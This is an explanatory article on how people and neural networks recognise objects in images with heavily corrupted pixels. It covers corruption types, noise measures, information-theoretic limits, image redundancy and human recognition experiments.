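# Recognising images with heavily corrupted pixels, in people and in neural networks

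## Kinds of pixel corruption and how recognition is measured

A digital image is a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel in a grey picture and three in a colour one. People can often name the object in a picture even when random values have replaced or obscured most of those numbers. Neural networks, which are programs that learn to classify images from labelled examples, can also do this under some conditions. Vision scientists corrupt images to find out how little information a viewer needs, and engineers do it to test how well a camera system will work with a faulty sensor or in a snowstorm.

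Malik, Crowder and Mingolla (2022), in *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently*, took colour photographs of 320 by 320 pixels and moved each pixel, with probability 0.8, to a random place in the same picture. About 20,000 of the 102,400 pixels stayed in place, and the other 80,000 were scattered among them as coloured speckle. Participants choosing from ten object names were right 64% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When every pixel was moved, they scored 13%. The 64% is a rough figure, because each setting used only three photographs, and participants could look for as long as they liked.

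### What each corruption destroys and leaves

| Corruption | What it does | What it destroys | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel replacement | Swaps each pixel, with probability p, for a random value unrelated to the image | The replaced pixels, entirely | The other pixels, exact and in place, at locations the viewer does not know |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Replaces pixels with black or white only | The replaced pixels, entirely | The other pixels, often easy to pick out because they are grey |
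| Additive noise | Adds a random amount to every pixel | The exact value of every pixel | A faint trace of the image in every pixel |
| Pixel shuffling | Moves a chosen fraction of pixels to random places in the image | The positions of the moved pixels | The unmoved pixels and the overall mix of colours |
| Phase scrambling | Shifts the waves that make up the image by random amounts | Edges, outlines and layout | The balance between coarse and fine detail |
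| Blur | Averages each pixel with its neighbours | Fine detail | The coarse layout |
| Masking | Blanks out pixels or regions | Everything in the blanked parts | The rest, exact, usually with visible gaps |

Pixel replacement keeps an original value x with probability 1 − p and replaces it with a random value r with probability p. The face-recognition tests in *General Regression and Representation Model for Classification* drew r uniformly from 0 to 255 and corrupted up to 90% of the pixels. The algorithm had no information about which pixels had been replaced, whereas with masking a viewer can usually see where the gaps are.

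Image engineers call pixel replacement "impulse noise", and *A deep convolutional neural network for salt-and-pepper noise removal* (2023) divides it into random-valued and salt-and-pepper noise. The density of salt-and-pepper noise is the probability that a pixel turns white plus the probability that it turns black. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) makes the common choice of setting these two probabilities equal.

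Corrupted pixels are easier to filter out when they can only be black or white. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, reduced their photographs to 30% contrast before adding salt-and-pepper noise. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), every clean pixel then lay between 0.35 and 0.65, while every false one was exactly 0 or 1. A program could have discarded all of the noise and none of the clean pixels by ignoring black and white. This method would not remove all of the noise if the false pixels took random values from the whole range.

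For additive noise, Geirhos and colleagues added a random amount between −w and w to each pixel of the same low-contrast pictures, with w as high as 0.9. Values that fell outside the scale became pure black or pure white. At the highest setting this happened to 44.4% of pixels, so very heavy additive noise starts to resemble salt-and-pepper noise.

It also matters whether neighbouring pixels receive the same error. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* (Jang, McCormack and Tong, 2021) compared white noise, which is drawn separately for every pixel, with spatially correlated noise, which looks like cloud. Averaging over a small neighbourhood weakens white noise because errors in opposite directions cancel, but it does little against correlated noise, where neighbouring errors go in the same direction.

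Jang and colleagues made their clouds by phase scrambling. Fourier analysis describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). Edges appear where the crests of many waves line up, and phase scrambling undoes that alignment by randomising the phases. According to *Attention deployment in natural scenes*, the procedure removes nearly all of a scene's content but keeps its amplitudes. A few clues to the category survive. In *Cortical and subcortical signatures of conscious object recognition*, participants who reported recognising something in a scrambled image named the original's category 61.7% of the time, which was above chance.

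"Phase noise" can refer to two different manipulations. Geirhos and colleagues shifted the phases of the photograph by up to 180 degrees in either direction, which broke up the object's outline. Jang and colleagues laid a phase-scrambled pattern over the photograph without changing the photograph's phases.

Pixel shuffling rearranges an image's pixels without creating new values. Crowder and Malik (2022) introduced it in *Robustness of Humans and Machines on Object Recognition with Extreme Image Transformations*, before the study with the 320-pixel photographs. The colours that remain can still help identify the image. A network that Malik and colleagues trained on completely shuffled photographs correctly named 47% of new ones.

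Blur and masking don't require randomness. Geirhos and colleagues blurred pictures 224 pixels wide using a filter with a spread of up to 40 pixels. *Feeling before knowing why* masks line drawings with a filter that deletes parts of each line, leaving the viewer to complete the object.

### Why "80% noise" is not one quantity

In *Adaptive robust sparse representation for face recognition*, "10% random noise" means that random values replace 10% of the pixels. In *Preferred Processing of Social Stimuli in Autism*, "100% noise" means that all of a picture's pixels are shuffled, which keeps their original values. An "80% noise" image therefore loses 80% of its original values under the first definition but keeps all of them under the second.

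Jang and colleagues used yet another measure, the signal-to-signal-plus-noise ratio or SSNR. They mixed a photograph S and a noise image N pixel by pixel, to make a test image T:

T = w · S + (1 − w) · N

The weight w is the SSNR. It runs from 0 (noise only) to 1 (clean image), whereas the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio has no upper limit. If a pixel has the value 200 in the photograph and 100 in the noise, then at an SSNR of 0.2 its blended value is 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120. Under 80% pixel replacement, the same pixel would keep its value of 200 with probability 0.2 and otherwise take a value that doesn't depend on the original.

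At an SSNR of 0.2, noise changes every pixel, apart from coincidences, rather than leaving 20% of them intact. Variance grows with the square of the weight, so if the photograph and noise have equal contrast and are unrelated, the photograph supplies 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.8²), or about 6%, of the variation in the image, not 20%.

Even among studies that replace pixels, percentages are hard to compare without knowing the viewing conditions. Partos, Cropper and Rawlings (2016), in *You Don’t See What I See*, replaced 70 to 77% of the pixels to bring faces close to the limit of visibility. Cropper, McCauley and colleagues (2020), in *Flowers in the Attic*, used the same method and needed only 44 to 50%. Partos and colleagues showed each image for one second, while Cropper and colleagues showed smaller faces for 180 milliseconds, off to one side of where the participant was looking. Both groups filtered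 the finished images to keep a single band of detail. This blended each pixel with its neighbours, so even the pixels that had not been replaced were altered.

Picture size also matters. *Robust Facial Expression Recognition via Compressive Sensing* describes faces in images of only 32 by 32 pixels as scarcely identifiable once more than 50% of the pixels are replaced. Half of such an image is 512 pixels, whereas about 20,000 pixels stayed in place in the shuffled photographs of Malik and colleagues.

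### How researchers measure recognition

Most of these experiments test core object recognition, which *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) defines as the fast and seemingly effortless ability to assign an object to an everyday category such as cat, car or house. Telling one's own cat from a dozen others is a further skill. Detection is a simpler skill, which Partos and colleagues tested by asking only whether a face was present. Someone who always answers "yes" will detect every face, so the detection rate can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate.

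The standard naming test, as Geirhos and colleagues designed it, is a forced choice among 16 categories. A small square appears for 300 milliseconds to fix the participant's gaze. The image follows for 200 milliseconds, and then a noise pattern covers the same spot for another 200. The participant has 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons (dog, truck, bottle and so on) and must guess if unsure. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

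The noise pattern shown after the image is called a mask, but it is unrelated to the type of corruption called masking. It is used to cut processing short. Later areas of the brain send signals back to earlier ones, whereas the networks in this comparison process an image in a single pass from input to answer. Showing the image briefly and following it promptly with a mask limits this feedback as much as a behavioural experiment can, but does not eliminate it.

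Networks are usually trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 narrow categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Their answers therefore also have to be converted into broader categories. Geirhos and colleagues added up a network's probabilities for the narrow categories within each of the 16 broad ones, and took the broad category with the largest total as its answer.

Other studies changed the procedure. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) included children as young as four, so it showed images for 300 milliseconds and let participants answer in their own time. Its salt-and-pepper noise affected at most 35% of pixels, while Geirhos and colleagues tested networks with up to 95%. Crowder and Malik offered five names per image, so chance accuracy was 20%, and they were the only two observers.

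Raw accuracies from tests with different numbers of options are not comparable. A simple correction assumes that a viewer either recognises the object or guesses evenly among m options. If a is the observed accuracy, the share of images that the viewer truly recognised is (a − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m). A viewer with 50% accuracy truly recognised 47% of the images if there were 16 options, 38% if there were five and none if there were two. Real viewers do not guess evenly, so the correction is approximate.

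To summarise performance across corruption levels, researchers plot accuracy against the level and read off a recognition threshold. Jang and colleagues tested people at ten SSNR levels, fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and took the SSNR at which the curve crossed 50% accuracy as the threshold. A lower SSNR threshold means better tolerance of noise, but when corruption is measured as the percentage of pixels replaced, a higher threshold means better tolerance.

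Jang and colleagues also measured thresholds with images that gradually emerged from pure noise. The SSNR rose by 0.025 every 400 milliseconds until the participant stopped the sequence and named the object. Correct answers earned more if they came early. This threshold depends partly on how willing a person is to take a risk, so it is not directly comparable with one measured using brief flashes.

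### The networks under test

Most of the networks in this research are convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters, often three pixels by three, across the image. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The next layer applies its own filters to the maps of these responses, so later layers draw on larger areas of the image. VGG-19 and ResNet-50 are well-known convolutional networks.

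A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. From the first layer onwards, an operation called attention can update each patch's numbers using information from every other patch, however distant.

Image-text models learn from pictures with captions instead of category labels. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It consists of an image network and a text network, trained together so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a new picture, CLIP finds the closest match among phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The image network can be convolutional or a transformer.

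These families often differ in training data as well as design, so a transformer's robustness may come from either. Huber and colleagues report that standard ImageNet training uses 1.3 million images, while the largest dataset used to train the models they discuss has 3.6 billion.

### Random, unfamiliar and adversarial change

Random corruption does not depend on the person or network being tested. A random number generator supplies the values, and researchers report the average accuracy over many draws.

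Whether a corruption is unfamiliar to a network, or "out-of-distribution", depends on the images it was trained on. Salt-and-pepper noise, for example, is unfamiliar to a network trained only on clean photographs, but not to one trained on images with such noise. People also have prior visual experience, although Geirhos and colleagues point out that nobody grows up seeing most of these exact distortions.

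An adversarial example is an image that a procedure has subtly altered so that a model confidently misclassifies it (Google DeepMind, 2024). The procedure searches for a damaging change within a size limit. A test with random noise estimates how often a network still classifies an image correctly after a random change, whereas an adversarial test checks whether it does so after every change within the limit. A network could classify an image correctly under 999,999 of a million random noise patterns and still fail on the one that a search would find.

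Researchers use the term "adversarial" loosely. Malik and colleagues call their shuffles simulated adversarial attacks, but they randomly selected which pixels to move, so their results concern random corruption.

The evidence needs to show how much information about the object survives a given corruption and which recognisers, human or artificial, use it. It also needs to show whether the ability to use that information gives any protection against an adversary who chooses how to change the pixels.

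## How much information about an image survives random pixels

A short calculation shows why an image can stay identifiable after noise has replaced most of its pixels. A black-and-white image of 128 by 128 pixels, with no greys, has N = 16,384 pixels. Each pixel has probability p of being replaced with the result of a coin flip. At p = 0.9, about 1,638 pixels keep their original values, and nothing in the image marks which ones.

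### Counting matches with a stored picture

Suppose that a template matcher has a stored copy of the original, along with copies of many other images. It counts how many pixels of the corrupted image agree with each copy and picks the copy with the most matches. A pixel that kept its value always agrees with the original, and a coin flip agrees half the time by luck. The probability of a match is therefore

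(1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2

which is 0.55 at p = 0.9. Over the whole image, the original should collect about 9,011 matches. An unrelated picture agrees only by luck and should collect 8,192, so the original leads by about 819.

These counts also vary by chance. The number of heads in N coin flips has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of √N/2, which is 64 here. The lead is 819/64 = 12.8 standard deviations. An unrelated picture would score that high about once in 10³⁷ attempts.

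In standard deviations, the general rule is

lead = (1 − p)√N

The expected lead in matches grows in proportion to the number of pixels, N, while random variation partly cancels out and grows only with √N. Each pixel favours the right answer by 55 to 45, but 16,384 pixels together make it nearly certain.

At p = 0.99 the lead shrinks to 0.01 × 128 = 1.28 standard deviations. The original would still score higher than a single unrelated picture about 82% of the time, but it would have the highest score among 1,000 pictures only about 3% of the time.

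Under this rule, larger images can also tolerate more corruption, because doubling the width makes up for halving the share of intact pixels. At p = 0.9, an image of 32 by 32 pixels gives a lead of only 3.2 standard deviations, while an image of 256 by 256 pixels gives 12.8 even at p = 0.95.

Real pictures are usually related; many photographs, for example, have bright sky above dark ground. Only the pixels where two templates differ help tell them apart. If a rival agrees with the original on a share s of the pixels, the original's lead is approximately (1 − p)√((1 − s)N), measured in standard deviations of the difference between the two counts. At p = 0.9, the original leads a rival that shares 90% of its pixels by 4.0 standard deviations, and the rival has the higher count about once in 40,000 trials. If the rival shares 99%, the lead falls to 1.3 standard deviations, and the rival has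 the higher count in about one trial in ten.

Grey levels make the matcher's task easier if its copy is exact. If the image has 256 evenly used grey levels, a random value is correct only once in 256 tries on average. At p = 0.9 the original should have about 1,696 exact matches, against 64 for an unrelated picture, with a standard deviation of 8. That lead of about 204 standard deviations disappears if the lighting brightens the scene by a single grey level, because the intact pixels no longer match the stored copy.

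For additive noise, the matcher multiplies each template pixel by the corresponding image pixel and sums the products. If the picture and the white noise have equal contrast, the matcher's lead is √N × w/(1 − w) standard deviations, where N is the number of pixels and w is the SSNR. For a 128-by-128 image at an SSNR of 0.2, the lead is 128 × 0.25 = 32 standard deviations.

### How many bits get through

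Information theory gives a limit that applies to every recogniser, not just a template matcher. It treats the noise as a communication channel that flips each black or white pixel with probability p/2. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that such a channel can carry at most

C = 1 − H(p/2) bits per pixel

where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) measures the uncertainty about an event of probability q. At p = 0.9 the noise flips 45% of the pixels, and C is about 0.0072. Multiplied by 16,384 pixels, that makes 118 bits. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely classes takes about 10 bits.

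In heavy noise, the whole image's capacity is about 0.72 times the square of the template matcher's lead. A lead of 12.8 gives 118 bits, and a lead of 1.28, at p = 0.99, gives 1.2 bits. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely classes takes about 10 bits, so no recogniser could do it reliably at p = 0.99 from an image of this size and type. The capacity falls below 10 bits at about p = 0.97.

Below that level, the bound does not guarantee recognition. Engineers can approach a channel's capacity by designing signals that differ from each other in many places and giving the receiver the full list of them. In photographs, which are not designed this way, neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other, and a husky may look more like a wolf than like another dog. The surviving bits may also describe the lighting or background instead of the object.

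*On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (Premkumar, 2025) estimated that only a small part of an image's information concerns its class. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from training pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture step by step. Premkumar measured the information that trained networks supply during this process and found that between one ten-thousandth and one thousandth of it related to the class label. These figures describe trained networks, and there are no exact values for real images to check them against.

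Most of the total information was in fine texture, which depends on precise relationships between neighbouring pixels. A little noise destroys those relationships but leaves the object visible. To test whether texture helps identify the class, Premkumar trained a network on handwritten digits to produce two summaries of each picture, one for the lightly noised stages (the first tenth of the process) and one for the rest. The second summary separated the digits into clear clusters, while the first showed almost no grouping. An image can therefore lose most of its information and still keep nearly everything that identifies its class.

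### Averaging neighbouring pixels

A recogniser without a stored copy of the image can still reduce independent noise by averaging nearby pixels. A block of k by k pixels contains k² independent errors, so averaging them divides the standard deviation of the noise by √k² = k. *Edify Image* (2024), a report on an image generator, works through the case of k = 2. The average of four independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of 1/2, which doubles the signal-to-noise ratio.

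In the black-and-white example, white is 1 and black is 0. At p = 0.9, a solid white area has an expected average of 0.55 and a solid black area has one of 0.45. Averaging over larger blocks reduces the noise but doesn't change this gap of 0.1.

| Block size | Blocks in the image | Standard deviation of the noise | Gap in standard deviations | Solid blocks judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
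| 1 × 1 | 16,384 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 4 × 4 | 1,024 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 66% |
| 8 × 8 | 256 | 0.063 | 1.6 | 79% |
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 0.031 | 3.2 | 95% |

The last column assumes that the recogniser classifies a block as white if its average is above 0.5. It classifies large blocks reliably, but they leave an image only eight blocks wide. Blocks that straddle an edge have intermediate averages, so averaging works only if the image has large areas of similar brightness.

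Natural images have such areas. Field (1987) showed that natural scenes share consistent statistical properties, contrary to the belief that they vary too widely for any general description. The best known is that the amplitude of the waves that make up an image falls roughly in inverse proportion to their frequency, so coarse waves are much stronger than fine ones. Ruderman (1994) confirmed that natural images also show scaling, meaning their statistics stay much the same when the image is enlarged or reduced.

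This pattern explains why averaging loses so little of the coarse content. If the waves are sorted into bands, with the frequencies in each band double those in the next coarser one, each band contains four times as many waves as the next coarser one. In a natural image, each of those waves has about a quarter of the variance, so every band contributes about the same total variance. White noise gives every wave the same variance, so its total variance quadruples with each finer band. Moving one band coarser therefore leaves the image's contribution about the same and halves the standard deviation of the noise.

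This effect is a problem for diffusion models, because their training depends on noise hiding the picture. *On the Importance of Noise Scheduling for Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that the same amount of independent noise destroys less information in a larger image, because its neighbouring pixels are more redundant. *Simple diffusion* (2023) adds that models generating large images therefore spend too little of the process at the noise levels where the overall layout forms.

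The standard correction gives a conversion between picture sizes. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) uses the formula

t′ = αt / (1 + (α − 1)t)

where t is the noise's share of the mixture (1 minus the SSNR) and α is the square root of the ratio between the two pixel counts. Going from 64 by 64 to 256 by 256 pixels multiplies the pixel count by 16, so α is 4, and a noise share of 0.5 becomes 0.8. In other words, an SSNR of 0.2 in the larger picture does about as much damage as an SSNR of 0.5 in the smaller one. Published SSNR thresholds are therefore hard to compare unless the pictures had the same number of pixels.

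### Why correlated noise is harder to remove

In *Relay Diffusion* (2023), independent noise strong enough to corrupt images of 64 by 64 pixels could fail to corrupt images of 256 by 256. The paper's solution is "block noise", in which neighbouring pixels have correlated errors. Averaging removes little of this noise, so it corrupts the coarse content as much as independent noise does in the smaller image.

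Noise that replaces whole blocks of pixels can also make a template matcher much less reliable. Suppose the 128-by-128 picture consists of solid tiles, each eight pixels wide, and one coin flip sets the colour of each replaced tile. At p = 0.9 the share of replaced pixels is the same as before, but there are only 256 independent pieces of evidence. The lead drops from 12.8 standard deviations to 0.1 × √256 = 1.6, and the capacity from 118 bits to less than 2.

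The phase-scrambled noise used by Jang and colleagues has the same kind of spectrum as a natural image, so it is correlated over many distances. The ratio of picture to noise is therefore about the same in every frequency band, and moving to a coarser scale does not improve that ratio. The object's edges and outlines still distinguish it from the noise.

### How redundant natural images are

Intact pixels help a viewer more if they predict the missing ones. Daniel Kersten measured this in *Predictability and Redundancy of Natural Images* (1987) by having people guess deleted grey levels in digitised pictures. From their guesses he calculated each picture's minimum redundancy, the smallest share of a pixel's raw information that the other pixels already supply. Across eight pictures it ranged from 46% for dense foliage to 74% for a face. A simple rule that predicted each pixel from its nearest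 neighbours did as well as people when the pictures were almost complete, but not when they were noisy.

Measuring all the information that pixels share is difficult because even distant pixels carry information about each other. *New Estimate for the Redundancy of Natural Images* describes the conventional method, which measures the shared information within increasingly large patches and divides it by the number of pixels. The paper instead proposes measuring how well a growing neighbourhood predicts one pixel, which gives a better estimate of the same limit.

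Neural networks now provide estimates for whole images. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to calculate how probable an image is. More probable images need fewer bits to describe. Photographs of 64 by 64 pixels averaged 3.36 bits per colour value, compared with 8 in uncompressed storage, which implies a redundancy of about 58%. Other models in their comparison gave between 2.99 and 3.81 bits, and the method of shrinking the photographs can alone change the figure by half a bit. Probability also differed greatly between images. Densely textured images were the least probable and sparse ones the most, which fits Kersten's contrast between foliage and a face.

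Redundancy limits how much an image can express but protects what it does express, much as repeating a word helps on a bad telephone line. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, John Wentworth, who researches the theory of abstraction, defines good abstractions as the information that survives repeated random resampling, though he expects subtle errors in his proofs. Each step picks one part of a system at random, discards its state, and draws a new state consistent with all the other parts. After many steps, only information shared by many parts remains. Each patch of metal in a spinning gear reveals the rotation speed, so the speed survives, but the jiggling of individual atoms does not. The definition fits "dog" badly, because a single atom reveals almost nothing about whether it belongs to a dog. A looser condition, discussed under *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, is that most random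 2% samples of the atoms should be enough to recognise the dog. But codes built with XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when two bits differ, can also meet this condition. They can spread an arbitrary message so that any 2% of the parts recovers it while a single part reveals nothing. The message is highly redundant, but it need not be a natural concept. Such codes require parts that hold enormous amounts of information, so limiting the size of the parts might exclude them, but the discussion does not prove this.

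### Where the category disappears

Diffusion models can also show how an image's class disappears as noise increases. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) adds a chosen amount of noise to an image and has a model remove it. An ideal model would return a random pick from all the images that could have produced the noisy one. The share of results that stay in the original class therefore indicates how much information about the class remains in the noisy image.

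In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a little noise changed only small details of an image. At a threshold noise level, the chance of getting back an image of the same class fell abruptly to nearly the level of random guessing. Some low-level details survived beyond the threshold and reappeared as parts of an object from another class. In tests on 344 pictures, with 128 runs for each, the drop came about 60 to 70% of the way through the noising process. That percentage is a position in the noise schedule and does not translate directly into a share of corrupted pixels.

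Near the critical noise level, small neighbourhoods no longer contain enough evidence. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the surrounding area a model needs to remove the noise from one place grew near this level until it was comparable to the entire image. A model can use the entire image without perceiving the object as a whole, since a template matcher also combines evidence from the entire image and has no representation of parts or their arrangement.

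### The ideal observer as a yardstick

An ideal observer sets the upper limit on performance at a given task. *Image-Computable Ideal Observers for Tasks with Natural Stimuli* defines it as a theoretical observer that makes the best use of the available information, given physical and biological constraints. In the black-and-white example, the template matcher is an ideal observer if the stored pictures are equally likely. At p = 0.9, each additional match makes a template 1.22 times (0.55/0.45) as probable relative to the others, so the template with the most matches is the best choice.

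The same holds for detecting a known pattern in additive white noise, according to *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images*. When the background is a natural image, template matching misses some of the available information because it ignores correlations between background pixels.

Researchers compare people with the ideal observer using a measure called efficiency. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* defines it as the square of the ratio between human and ideal sensitivity (d′). Sensitivity is the lead of the right answer, measured in standard deviations. If an observer's lead is 3.2 and the ideal observer's is 12.8, the observer's efficiency is (3.2/12.8)², or about 6%. Because the lead grows with √N, this observer does as well as an ideal observer that sees only 6% of the pixels. Measured human efficiency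 is usually far below 100%.

Estimates of human efficiency depend on whether the benchmark is ideal. *Using an ideal observer analysis to investigate the visual perceptual efficiency* tested people on emotional expressions in noisy faces. Its program compared each noisy face, pixel by pixel, with every picture in the experiment and chose the one with the highest correlation. The researchers increased the noise until the program was right 58.3% of the time, and used the remaining signal as the benchmark. But they used fractal noise, which is spatially correlated, and pixel-by-pixel matching is optimal only for independent noise. A program that accounted for correlations in the noise could have needed less signal, and people's efficiency would then be lower than the study's method implies.

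### What the calculation leaves out

The template matcher in the worked example is given the object's exact position, size and viewing angle. Without this information, it would need a template for every possible combination of the three. *Object similarity affects the perceptual strategy underlying invariant visual object recognition*, a study of rats, used an ideal observer that worked this way. It stored every view that each object could take and compared each test image with all of them.

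Such a search takes a lot of computing but reduces tolerance of noise only a little. Suppose that each of 1,000 objects can appear at 16,384 positions, in 16 sizes and from 64 angles. That makes about 17 billion templates, and identifying the right one takes 34 bits, instead of the 10 needed to identify the object alone. If the wrong templates were all unrelated to the image, the highest-scoring of them would be about 6.5 standard deviations above average. The right template would be well above that at p = 0.9, with a score of 12.8, but at p = 0.95 the two scores would be roughly equal.

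A template matcher needs a different adjustment when brightness and contrast are unknown, because it might respond strongly to a matching object or just to a high-contrast background. *Effects of target-amplitude and background-contrast uncertainty predicted by a normalized template-matching observer* shows that an ideal observer can handle both unknowns using an extended version of a simple template matcher, provided that it is given the probability of each brightness and contrast.

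Variation within a category is a bigger problem. A new photograph of a dog has no exact match among the stored pictures, and the closest stored dog may agree with it only slightly more often than chance. If the best template matches a share m of the clean picture's pixels, its lead becomes (1 − p)(2m − 1)√N. With m = 0.6 and p = 0.9, this is 2.56 standard deviations, compared with 12.8 for an exact match. Pictures from other categories can easily score as high because they share some of the dog picture's broad pattern of light and dark.

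A recogniser without stored templates has to learn from examples which features dogs share and which of those survive the noise. An ideal observer for this task would need to know how probable every possible image is for each category. Nobody knows these probabilities, and *Image-Computable Ideal Observers for Tasks with Natural Stimuli* notes that most findings from ideal observers come from relatively simple tasks and images. Researchers can compare how well people and networks name everyday objects in photographs, but they do not know how far either falls short of the best possible performance.

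## What people can recognise in degraded images

Most experiments on how people recognise objects in noise use additive noise. Pixel shuffling is more like pixel replacement because it leaves some pixels intact, although the shuffled pixels have the picture's own colours. Partos and colleagues replaced pixels, but tested only whether people could detect a face.

### Shuffled pixels

Malik and colleagues recruited 32 people online and kept the data from 30. Each participant practised on 11 images with feedback and then saw 102 test images without it. For each image, they chose one of the ten names and then rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

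| Chance that each pixel moves | Accuracy | Share recognised, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 64% | 60% |
| 100% | 13% | 3% |

Accuracy was still above 50% at the middle setting, so the recognition threshold lies between 80% and 100%. The experiment had no settings in between.

With only three photographs per setting, a single hard picture can change the result a lot. If everyone recognised two of the three and guessed at the third, the group would score 70%, not far from 64%. In another test in the same experiment, the researchers divided pictures into squares and shuffled half of the pixels within each square. Accuracy was 100% for squares 40 pixels wide, 47% for 80 and 99% for 160. The size of the squares is unlikely to have caused both the fall and the recovery, so the three photographs used for the 80-pixel squares were probably harder.

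Participants' confidence closely followed their accuracy across the different kinds of corruption, with a correlation above 0.98. They reported low confidence on the kinds of image they usually got wrong.

Crowder and Malik had earlier tested themselves on pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, enlarged for viewing, and scored 100% with half of the pixels shuffled. They acknowledge that they might have remembered some of the images from other conditions.

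Participants in both experiments had unlimited viewing time, so they could squint or lean back from the screen, which blurs the image and averages out some of the speckle. Their scores therefore reflect what people can work out with time, and people might do worse at a glance.

### Additive noise

Jang and colleagues asked twenty adults to sort noisy photographs into 16 categories. Each person completed two sessions, one with independent pixel noise and one with phase-scrambled noise. In each session they saw 800 photographs, each shown for 200 milliseconds at one of ten SSNR levels. The photographs were greyscale because colour can reveal some categories even in severe noise.

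People reached 50% accuracy at an average SSNR of 0.255 in pixel noise and 0.315 in phase-scrambled noise. If the photograph and the noise had equal contrast, the photograph would supply about 10% of the variation in the image at the first threshold and 17% at the second. People's wrong answers were spread fairly widely over the categories, though they confused animals with one another somewhat more often.

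People needed a stronger signal when neighbouring pixels had similar errors. Averaging nearby pixels works best when their errors are independent, which explains why similar errors made recognition harder. Phase-scrambled noise also contains cloudy shapes that a viewer might mistake for parts of an object.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the researchers did not match the two kinds of noise for contrast or for strength at each scale. The phase-scrambled noise might have covered the objects more heavily, but it was not harder for every recogniser, since standard networks had more trouble with the pixel noise. Brain scans of eight people fitted the human results, as the objects were easier to tell apart from activity in the visual cortex when they were shown in pixel noise than in phase-scrambled noise.

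This kind of noise only partly resembles everyday conditions such as smoke, snowflakes and smudges on a window. Jang and colleagues point out that these weaken the light from a scene as well as adding something to it. Outdoors, snow and smoke also move, so a viewer can combine several glimpses of the same object. A single image shown for 200 milliseconds does not allow this, so the thresholds probably underestimate what people can do when they look for longer at a changing scene.

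### Scrambled phases

Additive noise covers a photograph's edges but leaves them where they were. In *Phase noise and the classification of natural images*, Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner (2006) broke up the edges by shifting the phase of every wave in the photograph by a random amount. Participants saw two photographs with the same amount of phase noise side by side for 50 milliseconds and pressed a button to show which one contained an animal. Thirteen people did this with black-and-white photographs and another 13 with colour ones. Nobody saw the same photograph twice.

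Accuracy stayed close to 100% when the shifts ranged up to 90 degrees in either direction. At 120 degrees it was 75% in the paper's summary and "well above 75%" in its results section. Guessing would give 50%, so 75% means that participants recognised the animal in about half of the pairs and guessed in the rest. Colour improved accuracy by two or three percentage points.

At 180 degrees the phases were completely random, and accuracy was barely above chance. The slight advantage over chance probably came from the amplitudes. If a photograph contains many edges in one direction, its scrambled version still has faint streaks in that direction. Participants received feedback, which could have taught them to use such clues.

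Phase noise also makes the original picture fainter. When a wave is shifted by an angle φ, its match with the original wave falls to cos φ. Wichmann and colleagues estimated the overall match as the cosine of the average shift, which is 0.5 when shifts range up to 120 degrees. To test whether this fading explained the errors, they reduced the contrast of intact photographs by the equivalent amount and repeated the test. Participants did better with the faded photographs, so losing the alignment of edges seems to impair recognition separately from the fading.

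The comparison slightly favours the faded photographs. Averaging the cosine over all the shifts, instead of taking the cosine of the average shift, gives 0.41 rather than 0.5, so they should have been even fainter. Phase noise also keeps the total contrast constant, so noise replaces whatever contrast the original picture loses.

This experiment shows that people can tell which side an animal is on after a very short glance, even when outlines are heavily damaged. This is a modest skill, because a participant could choose the correct side after noticing a curved back or a patch of fur, without knowing whether the animal was a rhinoceros or a bird.

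### Low resolution and minimal images

Reducing an image's resolution removes fine detail without adding noise. Harmon and Julesz found in 1973 that people could still recognise a familiar face at 16 by 16 pixels, as Searston (2019) recounts in *How low can you go?*. Viewers can compare a familiar face with their memory of it, so the result does not mean that 256 pixels are enough to identify an unfamiliar face.

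In *How many pixels make an image?*, Torralba (2009) applied the same approach to scenes. People named the type of scene, such as a kitchen or a forest, with 81.8% accuracy from colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. According to the neuroscience blog xcorr, the full set of tests ranged from 4 by 4 to 128 by 128 pixels. People often beat chance even at the lowest resolution, and they reached 75% for outdoor scenes at 16 by 16. Indoor scenes needed more pixels, partly because their colours are less informative than those of outdoor scenes. A green picture is probably a forest, and a blue and beige one is probably a beach.

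Torralba also asked people to label the objects in these scenes. One person correctly labelled a bathroom sink about eight pixels wide and four high. The sink was unrecognisable on its own, so the label depended on the rest of the room. Nobody had told the viewer that the room was a bathroom, so they had to identify it from objects that were each too small to recognise alone.

People can perform above chance without seeing an object in the image. In Searston's experiments with paintings, birds and faces, people could tell categories apart at 2 by 2 pixels and recognise individual images reduced to a single pixel. A single pixel holds only an average colour, but remembering that colour is enough to do better than guessing.

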